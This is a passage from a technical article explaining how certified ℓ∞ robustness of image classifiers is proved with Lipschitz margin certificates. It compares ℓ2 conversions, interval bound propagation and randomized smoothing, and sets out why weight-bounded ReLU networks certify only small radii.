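# Certifying ℓ∞ robustness with Lipschitz margins and ℓ∞-distance neurons

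## Bounded pixel changes, Lipschitz constants and the margin certificate

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give a different answer. In image recognition, a change too faint to see can make a network misclassify, often with high confidence, a photograph it had classified correctly. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that no perturbation of a given size can change the prediction for a given image. One way to do this is to build the network so that its outputs cannot change faster than its input, in which case the outputs alone are enough to certify the prediction. How well this works depends on how the size of a change is measured. For perturbations that may change every pixel slightly, it worked poorly until researchers replaced the usual neurons with ones that compute a distance.

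*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the problem to two independent discoveries. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks at test time with malicious inputs. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They also bounded how much their networks could amplify a disturbance, and the bounds were very large. Many later defences withstood the attacks of their day but failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones, which is the practical reason to want a proof of robustness.

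### The size of a perturbation

To a classifier an image is a list x of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A perturbation is a second list δ of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. Two measures of its size matter here:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation δ is its Euclidean length. Under an ℓ2 bound, an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so under an ℓ∞ bound of ε, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. Both are ℓp norms, (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), in which the largest entry dominates more as p grows, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p → ∞.

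Research on ℓ∞ certification has settled on a few standard values of ε. They are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits; 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes; and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still used these five settings. The fractions are in 255ths because computers store images with 256 brightness levels per channel, so 1/255 is a single step. Classifiers can withstand far larger changes on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white. But at ε = 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, making it impossible for any classifier to tell them apart, and 0.3 is more than halfway to that limit.

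### Lipschitz constants and how they compose

Let f be the function that takes an image to its list of class scores; the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant of f in a given norm is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Put differently, L is the largest factor by which f can magnify a change of input.

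A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in its input. For example, raising both inputs of x₁ + x₂ by ε raises the sum by 2ε. This change has size ε in the ℓ∞ norm and √2·ε in the ℓ2 norm, so the constants are 2 and √2, respectively. For a sum of d inputs, the constants are d and √d. They differ by a factor of √d, which is also the factor by which Euclidean guarantees weaken under ℓ∞ perturbations.

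An affine layer computes Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a bias vector b. Its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant depends only on W, because the bias cancels in the difference of two outputs. If no input changes by more than ε, an output with weights w₁, …, w_d changes by at most (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)·ε. It reaches this bound when every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The constant is therefore the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W, which is called the matrix ∞-norm and written ‖W‖∞. For the ℓ2 norm, the constant is the largest singular value of W.

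A deep network is a chain of layers, and constants multiply along the chain. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, applying the definition twice gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖

The rule requires only that the output of f and the input of g be measured in the same norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), proves the rule for all ℓp norms.

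The product is an upper bound, and it can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose a first layer copies a number x into the pair (x, x) and a second layer subtracts one entry from the other. The output is always zero, so the true constant is 0, but the layers have ℓ∞ constants of 1 and 2, so their product is 2. The product doesn't account for the cancellation between layers. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) found that, for a conventionally trained convolutional network in the ℓ2 norm, the layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the largest slope they could find by search. A guarantee based on such a bound shrinks by the same factor.

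The usual remedy is to bound the constant in advance instead of estimating it afterwards. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, whatever its depth. Brau and colleagues describe this as by far the most common design. Setting the bound at 1 rather than another value loses nothing in principle, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the constant and the gaps between scores by ten. But bounding every layer restricts the functions the network can express, to a degree that depends heavily on the norm.

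### From margin to certified radius

The margin of a correctly classified input is the score of its class minus the highest score among the other classes. Given a known Lipschitz constant, we can convert this margin into a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the prediction provably cannot change. The proof below follows *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022).

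Let m be the margin, and suppose that some perturbation δ makes a rival class's score at least as high as the correct class's. If the correct class's score falls by a and the rival's rises by b, then a + b ≥ m, because the gap between the two scores was at least m before the perturbation.

Now consider how far the whole list of scores has moved. Leaving out the other classes can only shorten a vector, so the movement has ℓp length at least (|a|^p + |b|^p)^(1/p). Under the condition a + b ≥ m this expression is smallest when the two scores meet halfway, with a = b = m/2, and its value there is 2^(1/p)·m/2. The Lipschitz property meanwhile caps the movement at L·‖δ‖p. Putting the two together, any perturbation that changes the prediction must satisfy

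‖δ‖p ≥ c · m / L,  where c = 2^(1/p)/2

and every smaller perturbation leaves the prediction as it was. For the ℓ2 norm c is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For the ℓ∞ norm 2^(1/p) tends to 1 and c is 1/2. The ℓ∞ case also has a direct reading: each score can move by at most L·‖δ‖∞, the correct one down and the rival up, so the gap closes at no more than twice that rate.

Suppose an ℓ∞ 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class a score of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.7. The margin is 0.2, and the certified radius is half of that, 0.1, because a perturbation smaller than 0.1 keeps the correct class's score above 0.8 and every other score below 0.8. A perturbation of exactly 0.1 could produce a tie. Such a network would need a margin above 0.6 to certify an MNIST digit at ε = 0.3, but only about 0.063 to certify a CIFAR-10 photograph at ε = 8/255.

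Tsuzuku and colleagues stated the ℓ2 form in 2018, as a radius of m/(√2·L). They also gave a variant for networks whose last layer is affine, which bounds the difference between two scores directly from the difference between their weight vectors. Luo and colleagues use a related method for general p, bounding the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself with Hölder's inequality. They get m/(2^(1−1/p)·L), which equals the general formula because 2^(1/p)/2 = 1/2^(1−1/p).

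The constant c cannot be increased. Zhang and colleagues point out that for any margin there is a Lipschitz function on which a perturbation of size exactly c·m/L makes the two scores equal. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires a larger margin or knowledge of the network beyond the scores and L. For a particular network, the certified radius may still be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest change of class, since the scores may change more slowly around the input than L allows.

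The computation takes one pass through the network, and the resulting radius shows whether the prediction is certified for any given ε. By contrast, deciding exactly whether a prediction of an ordinary ReLU network (one whose activation replaces negative numbers by zero) can change within a given ε is NP-complete, and the exact methods scale badly with network size. Brau and colleagues stress that certification establishes only that a prediction is stable. A network that confidently misclassifies an image can be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood of it. Benchmarks therefore count a certified image only if the network also classifies it correctly.

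### Clean, PGD and certified accuracy

Papers in this field report up to three accuracies for a network. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at ε is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. PGD accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a projected gradient descent attack.

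*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack and gives its update rule. The attack starts at or near the original image and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step α in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ loss) )

Here Π projects the image back into the allowed region, which for an ℓ∞ perturbation means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. After many steps, often from several random starting points, the attacker checks whether any resulting image fools the network.

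The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, because every image with a valid certificate is robust, and PGD accuracy is an upper bound, because a robust image survives every attack. But PGD can miss a perturbation that causes a misclassification. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an MNIST eight that a small network still classified as an eight after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

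certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so the smaller the gap between them, the more precisely the true value is known. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST at ε = 0.3, a network with sorting activations (GroupSort) reached 97.0% clean accuracy, 34.0% under PGD and 2.0% certified, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 2% to 34%. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports a network with 98.26% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 98.27% under a strong combination of attacks, which leaves a range of about 0.01 percentage points.

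A low certified accuracy is ambiguous because it depends on the proof method as well as the network. Mao and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on images altered by PGD (adversarial training). It kept 98.97% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, and they recorded its certified accuracy as roughly zero. The network was too hard to analyse, and nobody had shown those images to be vulnerable. A classifier that always answers "cat" is provably robust on every image but has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in all three columns, so certified accuracy means little without clean accuracy beside it.

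### Interval bound propagation

The main rival to Lipschitz certificates under ℓ∞ perturbations is interval bound propagation (IBP), and some later Lipschitz designs use it for their final layers. It begins with the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε for each pixel and carries a lower and an upper bound for every unit through the network. If the intervals entering an affine layer have centres μ and half-widths r, those leaving it have

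centre Wμ + b  and  half-width |W| r

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. An increasing activation such as ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval separately. The prediction is certain if the lower bound of the correct class ends up above the upper bounds of all the others. Mao and colleagues give a small example, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, its ReLU between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2, which proves that y is never negative.

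IBP takes about as much computation as two passes through the network, and it has to run again for each ε. Like the product of Lipschitz constants, it does not account for cancellation. When one layer copies x and the next subtracts the copies, the output is always zero, but IBP returns an interval of half-width 2ε around it. On an arbitrary network, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. Gowal and colleagues found that training can make them tight if the loss includes the IBP bound and ε rises slowly from zero. According to Melis and colleagues, all the leading certified training methods of 2026 combine IBP with adversarial training.

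## What is lost when a Euclidean certificate is used for ℓ∞ perturbations

The layer designs that Brau and colleagues catalogue aim to be 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. The resulting certificates also hold for ℓ∞ perturbations, but only for much smaller ones, because a tiny change to every pixel adds up to a long vector. If no coordinate of δ moves by more than ε, then

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d·ε²) = ε√d

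The ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε fill a cube around the image. At the cube's corners, every coordinate has moved up or down by exactly ε, so the corners lie at ℓ2 distance ε√d from the image, where d is the number of coordinates. An ℓ2 ball of radius R around the image contains the whole cube exactly when ε√d ≤ R. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, and R alone does not guarantee a larger one.

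A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε = 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which it reaches at the corners of the cube. A perturbation drawn uniformly at random from the cube has an average squared length of dε²/3, and in high dimensions nearly all of the cube lies about 0.58·ε√d from its centre. Covering only these typical perturbations, and not the corners, would therefore improve the conversion by at most a factor of √3.

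### When the factor is real

Whether a classifier is really √d times more sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations depends on its gradient. Take a differentiable function f with one output, such as the difference between two class scores, and let g be the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ changes f by about g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε does best to push the image along g, which changes f by ε‖g‖₂. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best choice is to move every pixel by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, just as for the weights of an affine layer. This changes f by ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of f is thus the largest ℓ2 norm of its gradient, and the ℓ∞ constant is the largest ℓ1 norm. For every vector g,

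‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖g‖₂

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient g are equal when only one entry of g is nonzero. The ℓ1 norm reaches its upper limit, √d‖g‖₂, when all entries have the same absolute value. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d amounts to assuming that the gradient is spread evenly over the whole image.

That assumption is correct for the function f = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d, a rescaled average brightness. Its ℓ2 constant is 1, but raising every pixel by ε raises f by ε√d, so its ℓ∞ constant is √d. If f lies 0.3 above the threshold between two classes, an attacker needs an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.3 or an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.3/√d. The converted certificate also gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3/√d, so no method could certify a larger one.

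For f = x₁, which reads a single pixel, the conversion divides the certified radius by √d unnecessarily, because the Lipschitz constant is 1 in both norms. If the pixel lies 0.3 above the threshold, an attacker must change it by 0.3 in either norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, the converted certificate is 0.3/55.4, or about 1.4/255, while the true radius is 76.5/255. The loss is smaller for functions such as (x₁ + … + x_k)/√k, which use k pixels equally. Dividing by √k would be enough for these functions, so dividing by √d makes the certified radius too small by a factor of √(d/k).

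Where a trained network falls between these extremes has to be measured, but a gradient can be spread out without any special structure. If the entries of g looked like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, ‖g‖₁ would be about 0.8·√d·‖g‖₂, or 44 times the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10. Most of the √d factor would then reflect the network's actual sensitivity to ℓ∞ perturbations rather than looseness in the bound. An ℓ2 constraint does not discourage such gradients, because it treats a gradient of ℓ2 norm 1 the same whether it is concentrated on one input coordinate or spread over all 3,072. Calculating the ℓ∞ constant of a trained ℓ2 network more tightly might therefore recover little. Large ℓ∞ certificates require training a network whose gradient has a small ℓ1 norm.

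### Constraining the network in ℓ∞ instead

Moving to an ℓ∞ constraint gives up almost nothing in principle. Let F be an ℓ2 1-Lipschitz network. The largest entry of a vector never exceeds its Euclidean length, so

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖∞ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖x − x′‖∞

Dividing all scores by √d therefore turns F into an ℓ∞ 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions. If F has margin m on some image, the rescaled network has margin m/√d and certifies an ℓ∞ radius of half that, m/(2√d). Converting the ℓ2 certificate m/√2 to ℓ∞ gives m/(√2·√d), which is √2 times larger because the constants c in the two margin certificates differ by that factor.

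Even the √2 disappears if the ℓ∞ function need not be a rescaled copy of F. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score equals the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary, so the certificate is as large as possible. Similarly, each class can be given a score equal to the ℓ∞ distance from x to the edge of that class's region, positive inside the region and negative outside. These scores are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. If the nearest change of class lies at distance r, the predicted class scores r and every other class scores −r or less. The margin is then at least 2r, and half the margin certifies the full r. So for any ℓ2 network, there is an ℓ∞ 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions and certificates at least as large as the converted ones. This does not show whether a network of practical size can represent that function or whether training can find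 it.

### Converted radii on image datasets

Work on ℓ2 certification usually reports accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and sometimes at 1. These radii are not directly comparable to ℓ∞ radii, even though both are often written as fractions of 255. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a single pixel value to change by 36 brightness levels, but it is too small to allow every pixel value to change by even one level. The table divides the ℓ2 radii by √d, assuming the usual 224 × 224 crop for ImageNet. Its last column gives the ℓ2 radius needed for a standard ℓ∞ perturbation size, or for a single brightness level on ImageNet.

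| Dataset | d | √d | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 72/255 | ℓ2 108/255 | ℓ2 1 | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 1.29/255 | 2.57/255 | 3.86/255 | 9.1/255 | 8.4 for ε = 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.65/255 | 1.30/255 | 1.95/255 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 for ε = 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 110.9 | 0.32/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.97/255 | 2.3/255 | 0.43 for ε = 1/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 0.09/255 | 0.19/255 | 0.28/255 | 0.66/255 | 1.52 for ε = 1/255 |

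On CIFAR-10, the easier ℓ∞ setting, 2/255, requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, slightly more than the largest of the three common radii. The harder setting, 8/255, requires four times as much. On ImageNet, every converted radius in the table is below one brightness level. Since stored images have whole brightness levels, the only stored image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.66/255 is the original. The conversion loses information that the ℓ2 certificate behind that figure provides, since its radius of 1 covers, for example, any change of one level in each of up to about 65,000 of the 150,528 values.

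### What current ℓ2 networks certify

Recent ℓ2 networks rely on orthogonal weight matrices, for which WᵀW is the identity. An orthogonal matrix preserves the Euclidean length of every vector, so a layer neither magnifies a perturbation nor shrinks the differences that separate the classes. But it does not preserve the ℓ∞ norm. For example, a rotation can turn the corner (ε, …, ε) into (ε√d, 0, …, 0). Bounding such a network layer by layer in the ℓ∞ norm could loosen the bound by a factor of up to the square root of the width at every layer, while converting the finished ℓ2 certificate loosens it by √d only once.

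Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained matrix V by the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix reverses every direction that the columns of V span and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. The formula gives an exactly orthogonal matrix, whereas some earlier designs approximated orthogonality iteratively and risked breaking the guarantee. For convolutions, the network (BRONet) applies the formula separately at each frequency after a Fourier transform. Lai and colleagues also show that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity and cannot give every training example a large margin. Their training loss therefore stops rewarding increases in margins that are already large, which leaves capacity for the other examples.

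In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid such formulas by training the orthogonal matrices directly. Each update multiplies the current matrix by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so the product stays orthogonal apart from small numerical errors, which the training procedure corrects once per pass through the data. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, the network shifts some of its channels by one position, which only rearranges numbers and so preserves length. These more efficient operations allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

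Both papers report certified accuracy only in the ℓ2 norm. The next table lists ℓ∞ radii obtained by dividing the published ℓ2 radii by √d. Networks marked "generated" were also trained on images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Converted ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6% | 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, generated | 87.2% | 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 54.5% |
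| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (64 million parameters) | 81.5% | 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (512 million), generated | 92.7% | 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet, LipNeXt (256 million) | 45.5% | 108/255 | 0.97/255 | 18.0% |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 49.3% | 108/255 | 0.28/255 | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, BRONet, generated | 52.3% | 108/255 | 0.28/255 | 21.6% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt (2 billion) | 41.0% | 1 | 0.66/255 | 22.4% |

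The best CIFAR-10 network here provably withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of nearly two brightness levels on 55.8% of test images. Enlarging a network does not by itself raise certified accuracy. When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL, an older design with almost orthogonal layers, reaches 49.0% certified accuracy at this radius without generated images, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

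Training for a larger ℓ2 radius lowers accuracy. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for ℓ2 radii of 36/255 and 1. The two-billion-parameter version has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at the smaller radius. At radius 1, these fall to 41.0% and 22.4%, and the corresponding ℓ∞ radius is still below one brightness level.

Their CIFAR-10 results stop at a Euclidean radius of 108/255, or 0.42, about a quarter of the 1.74 that ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 require. Lai and colleagues examined how certified radii vary between images on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. With their loss, the median radius was 0.284 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so a radius of 1.74 lies more than five standard deviations above the median. A network trained for such a radius would have a different distribution of margins, but the ImageNet results suggest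 that it would lose a good deal of clean accuracy.

### Randomized smoothing meets the same factor

Randomized smoothing reaches ℓ2 certificates by another route. It takes any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of an image, and returns the class that the classifier picks most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the most common and second most common class. The answer then provably stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of

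(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The principle resembles the margin certificate: averaging over noise forces the class probabilities to change slowly, so a gap between them becomes a radius. But the probabilities are known only from samples, which makes the certificate itself probabilistic. According to Hu and colleagues, it also takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, where a Lipschitz certificate takes one.

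Dividing the Euclidean radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ certificate. In 2020, three groups studied whether a different kind of noise could avoid this division, and all found that the dependence on d remains.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. Their proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all pixels, the same function for which the √d loss is real. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, while an attacker who raises every pixel by ε raises the sum by εd. The two are equal at ε = σ/√d, so a perturbation a few times larger is enough to change the majority. In the ℓ∞ norm, no certificate can exceed

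σ/(2√2·√d) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂)

For p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, this limit is about 7.1·σ/√d, and Gaussian noise certifies 2.3·σ/√d, so another distribution could at best triple the radius. Uniform noise over a cube, the natural choice against an ℓ∞ attacker, is much worse because its largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

Correlated noise does not help either. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) require the certificate to hold for every base classifier. The noise must then be so wide that shifting it by any allowed perturbation barely changes its distribution. An ℓ∞ attacker has at least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts available, each with a length of order ε√d. To mask them all, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Since pixel brightness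 has a fixed range, the noise overwhelms the image when d is large enough.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, regard a proof that the noise must be large as only indirect evidence, because it does not directly limit the smoothed classifier's accuracy. Their own theorem does. It lets the noise distribution vary arbitrarily from image to image and assumes only that well-separated images remain distinguishable after smoothing. Even with this freedom, a method that uses only the probability of the correct class cannot certify nontrivial accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d. Gaussian noise attains this order, so it is optimal up to a constant.

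The restriction to class probabilities is essential because they cannot distinguish a base classifier that reads one pixel from one that sums them all, so the certificate has to allow for the sum. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that collects more statistics about the base classifier and certifies larger radii, but runs about 100 times slower. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes another method, double sampling, which also measures the class probability under a second noise distribution. Its inventors proved that it can certify ℓ2 radii of order √d, and dividing such a radius by √d would give an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink with the dimension.

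Higher resolution also need not do as much harm as the factor √d suggests. The survey cites an argument from early work on smoothing that larger images tolerate more noise. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, in proportion to √d. Certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius hardly changed. An enlarged image repeats the same content over more pixels, so a classifier can average away the extra noise. The same holds for Lipschitz networks, because copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block doubles √d but also doubles every ℓ2 distance between images, so margins can double too. Part of the reason ImageNet results look poor is therefore that papers usually report the same ℓ2 radii at every resolution. However, real high-resolution photographs are less repetitive than enlarged ones, and the experiment does not show how much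 extra noise they tolerate.

### From 2/255 to 8/255

At small ε, a converted certificate can beat methods designed for ℓ∞ perturbations. Blum and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.435, which is 2/255 multiplied by √3,072, and smoothed it with noise of σ = 0.12. Converted to the ℓ∞ norm, it had 62.6% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 78.8% clean accuracy. An earlier smoothed classifier by Salman and colleagues reached 60.8% after the same conversion. The other methods in the comparison certified ℓ∞ perturbations directly. The best of them reached 54.0%, and interval bound propagation reached 50.0%. The smoothed classifiers had higher certified accuracy even though conversion divides the certified radius by about 55, but their certificates, unlike the others, were probabilistic. LipNeXt's 2026 figure of 55.8% is also lower than theirs, even at the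 slightly smaller radius of 1.95/255.

The advantage does not carry over to 8/255, because the required noise grows in proportion to ε. Yang and colleagues certify each image from 100,000 noisy copies with a failure probability of 0.1%. Under these settings, the ℓ2 radius cannot exceed about 3.8·σ, even if the classifier labels every copy correctly. With σ = 0.12, the limit is 0.46, or 2.1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the smoothed classifier cannot certify any image at 8/255. Certifying 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which requires a σ of at least 0.46, nearly half the range from black to white, and works only for images that the classifier labels correctly on practically every noisy copy. If it is right on 90% of the copies, σ has to be about 1.36, which is more than the full range. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, certified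 40.06% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 with a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm itself.

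## Why bounding the weights of ordinary layers gives poor ℓ∞ certificates

The simplest way to make a network 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm is to keep ordinary layers and bound their weights. Each layer computes

x ← σ(Wx + b),  with |wᵢ₁| + … + |wᵢd| ≤ 1 for every row i of W

where the activation σ acts on each coordinate separately and is itself 1-Lipschitz, like ReLU or the absolute value. The condition on the rows means that ‖W‖∞ ≤ 1, so neither the affine part of a layer nor its activation can enlarge an ℓ∞ perturbation. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and half its margin is a certified radius. Zhang and colleagues call this design a standard Lipschitz network.

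The certificates are valid and require almost no computation, but their radii are small. Under the row condition, every unit is at best a weighted average of its inputs, apart from signs and the bias, and averaging dilutes the effect of each input.

### Early results

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues wrote that earlier certificates based on a global Lipschitz constant were orders of magnitude smaller than one brightness level, even for small networks. Their training method produced larger certificates for Euclidean perturbations. Zhang and colleagues credit the same work with showing that standard Lipschitz networks certify only a vanishingly small ℓ∞ radius.

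In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of the two layers' ∞-norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region. A stronger one lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. Adding layers helped little, and deeper networks were hard to optimise with this penalty.

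The images allow much larger certificates. Huster and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. For 95% of images, it was at least 0.98 on MNIST and 0.392 on CIFAR-10. They also proved that if the classes in a dataset lie more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies every example correctly with a radius of c/2. With these distances as c, the radius would be 0.49 on MNIST and about 50/255 on CIFAR-10, well above the usual test values of 0.3 and 8/255. The function in their proof puts a cone around each training example and would probably generalise poorly, but its existence shows that a Lipschitz constraint alone does not force small radii on training data.

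### The absolute value needs twice the bound

Huster and colleagues found that the weakness already appears with a function of one variable. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and two ReLU units represent it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first layer has rows (1) and (−1), so its ∞-norm is 1, and the second has weights (1, 1), so its ∞-norm is 2. The product of these norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2 for |x|, whose true constant is 1. Scaling the weights down to meet the row condition changes the function to |x|/2, which halves every margin.

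No other arrangement of ReLU layers does better. The proof uses a quantity that Huster and colleagues call the intrinsic variability of the slope. For a function of one variable, it is the total amount by which the slope rises and falls from left to right, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends. A straight line of slope 1 has the value 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. ReLU(x) has the value 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, because its slope rises from 0 to 1. For |x| the slope rises from −1 to 1, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Applying ReLU to a function never increases this value, and a weighted sum multiplies it by at most the sum of the absolute weights. If the layer norms multiply to k, the value is therefore at most 2k along any straight line through the input space, so a network that computes |x| must have k ≥ 2.

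The loss is greater for functions that bend more often. The slope of sin(x) goes from 1 to −1 and back in each wave, which adds 4 to the total change in slope. To approximate n waves closely, a ReLU network needs a Lipschitz bound of about 2n, although sin(x) is 1-Lipschitz.

### The OR of two bits

This proof is specific to ReLU. With the absolute value as the activation, for example, a single unit computes |x|. But with two inputs, some loss is unavoidable whatever the activation.

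The logical OR of two bits is 1 if at least one is 1. The table compares a unit that averages the bits with one that takes their maximum.

| Input | Class | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | max(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. The maximum separates the classes with a threshold of 1/2, and an attacker has to change an input by 1/2 to reach it. No classifier can have a larger radius, because the two classes are only 1 apart. For the average, the best threshold is 1/4, and raising both bits of (0, 0) by 1/4 reaches it. The certified radius is therefore 1/4, half the radius for the maximum.

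Unequal weights do not help. Switching on the first bit changes the weighted sum by |w₁|, and switching on the second changes it by |w₂|. Since |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 1, at least one of these changes is at most 1/2. A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase either change.

With d bits, the average is 0 if all bits are 0 and 1/d if exactly one is 1, so the radius falls to 1/(2d). For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the radius is about 0.0006, or a sixth of a brightness level.

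### A general limit of 1/(2d)

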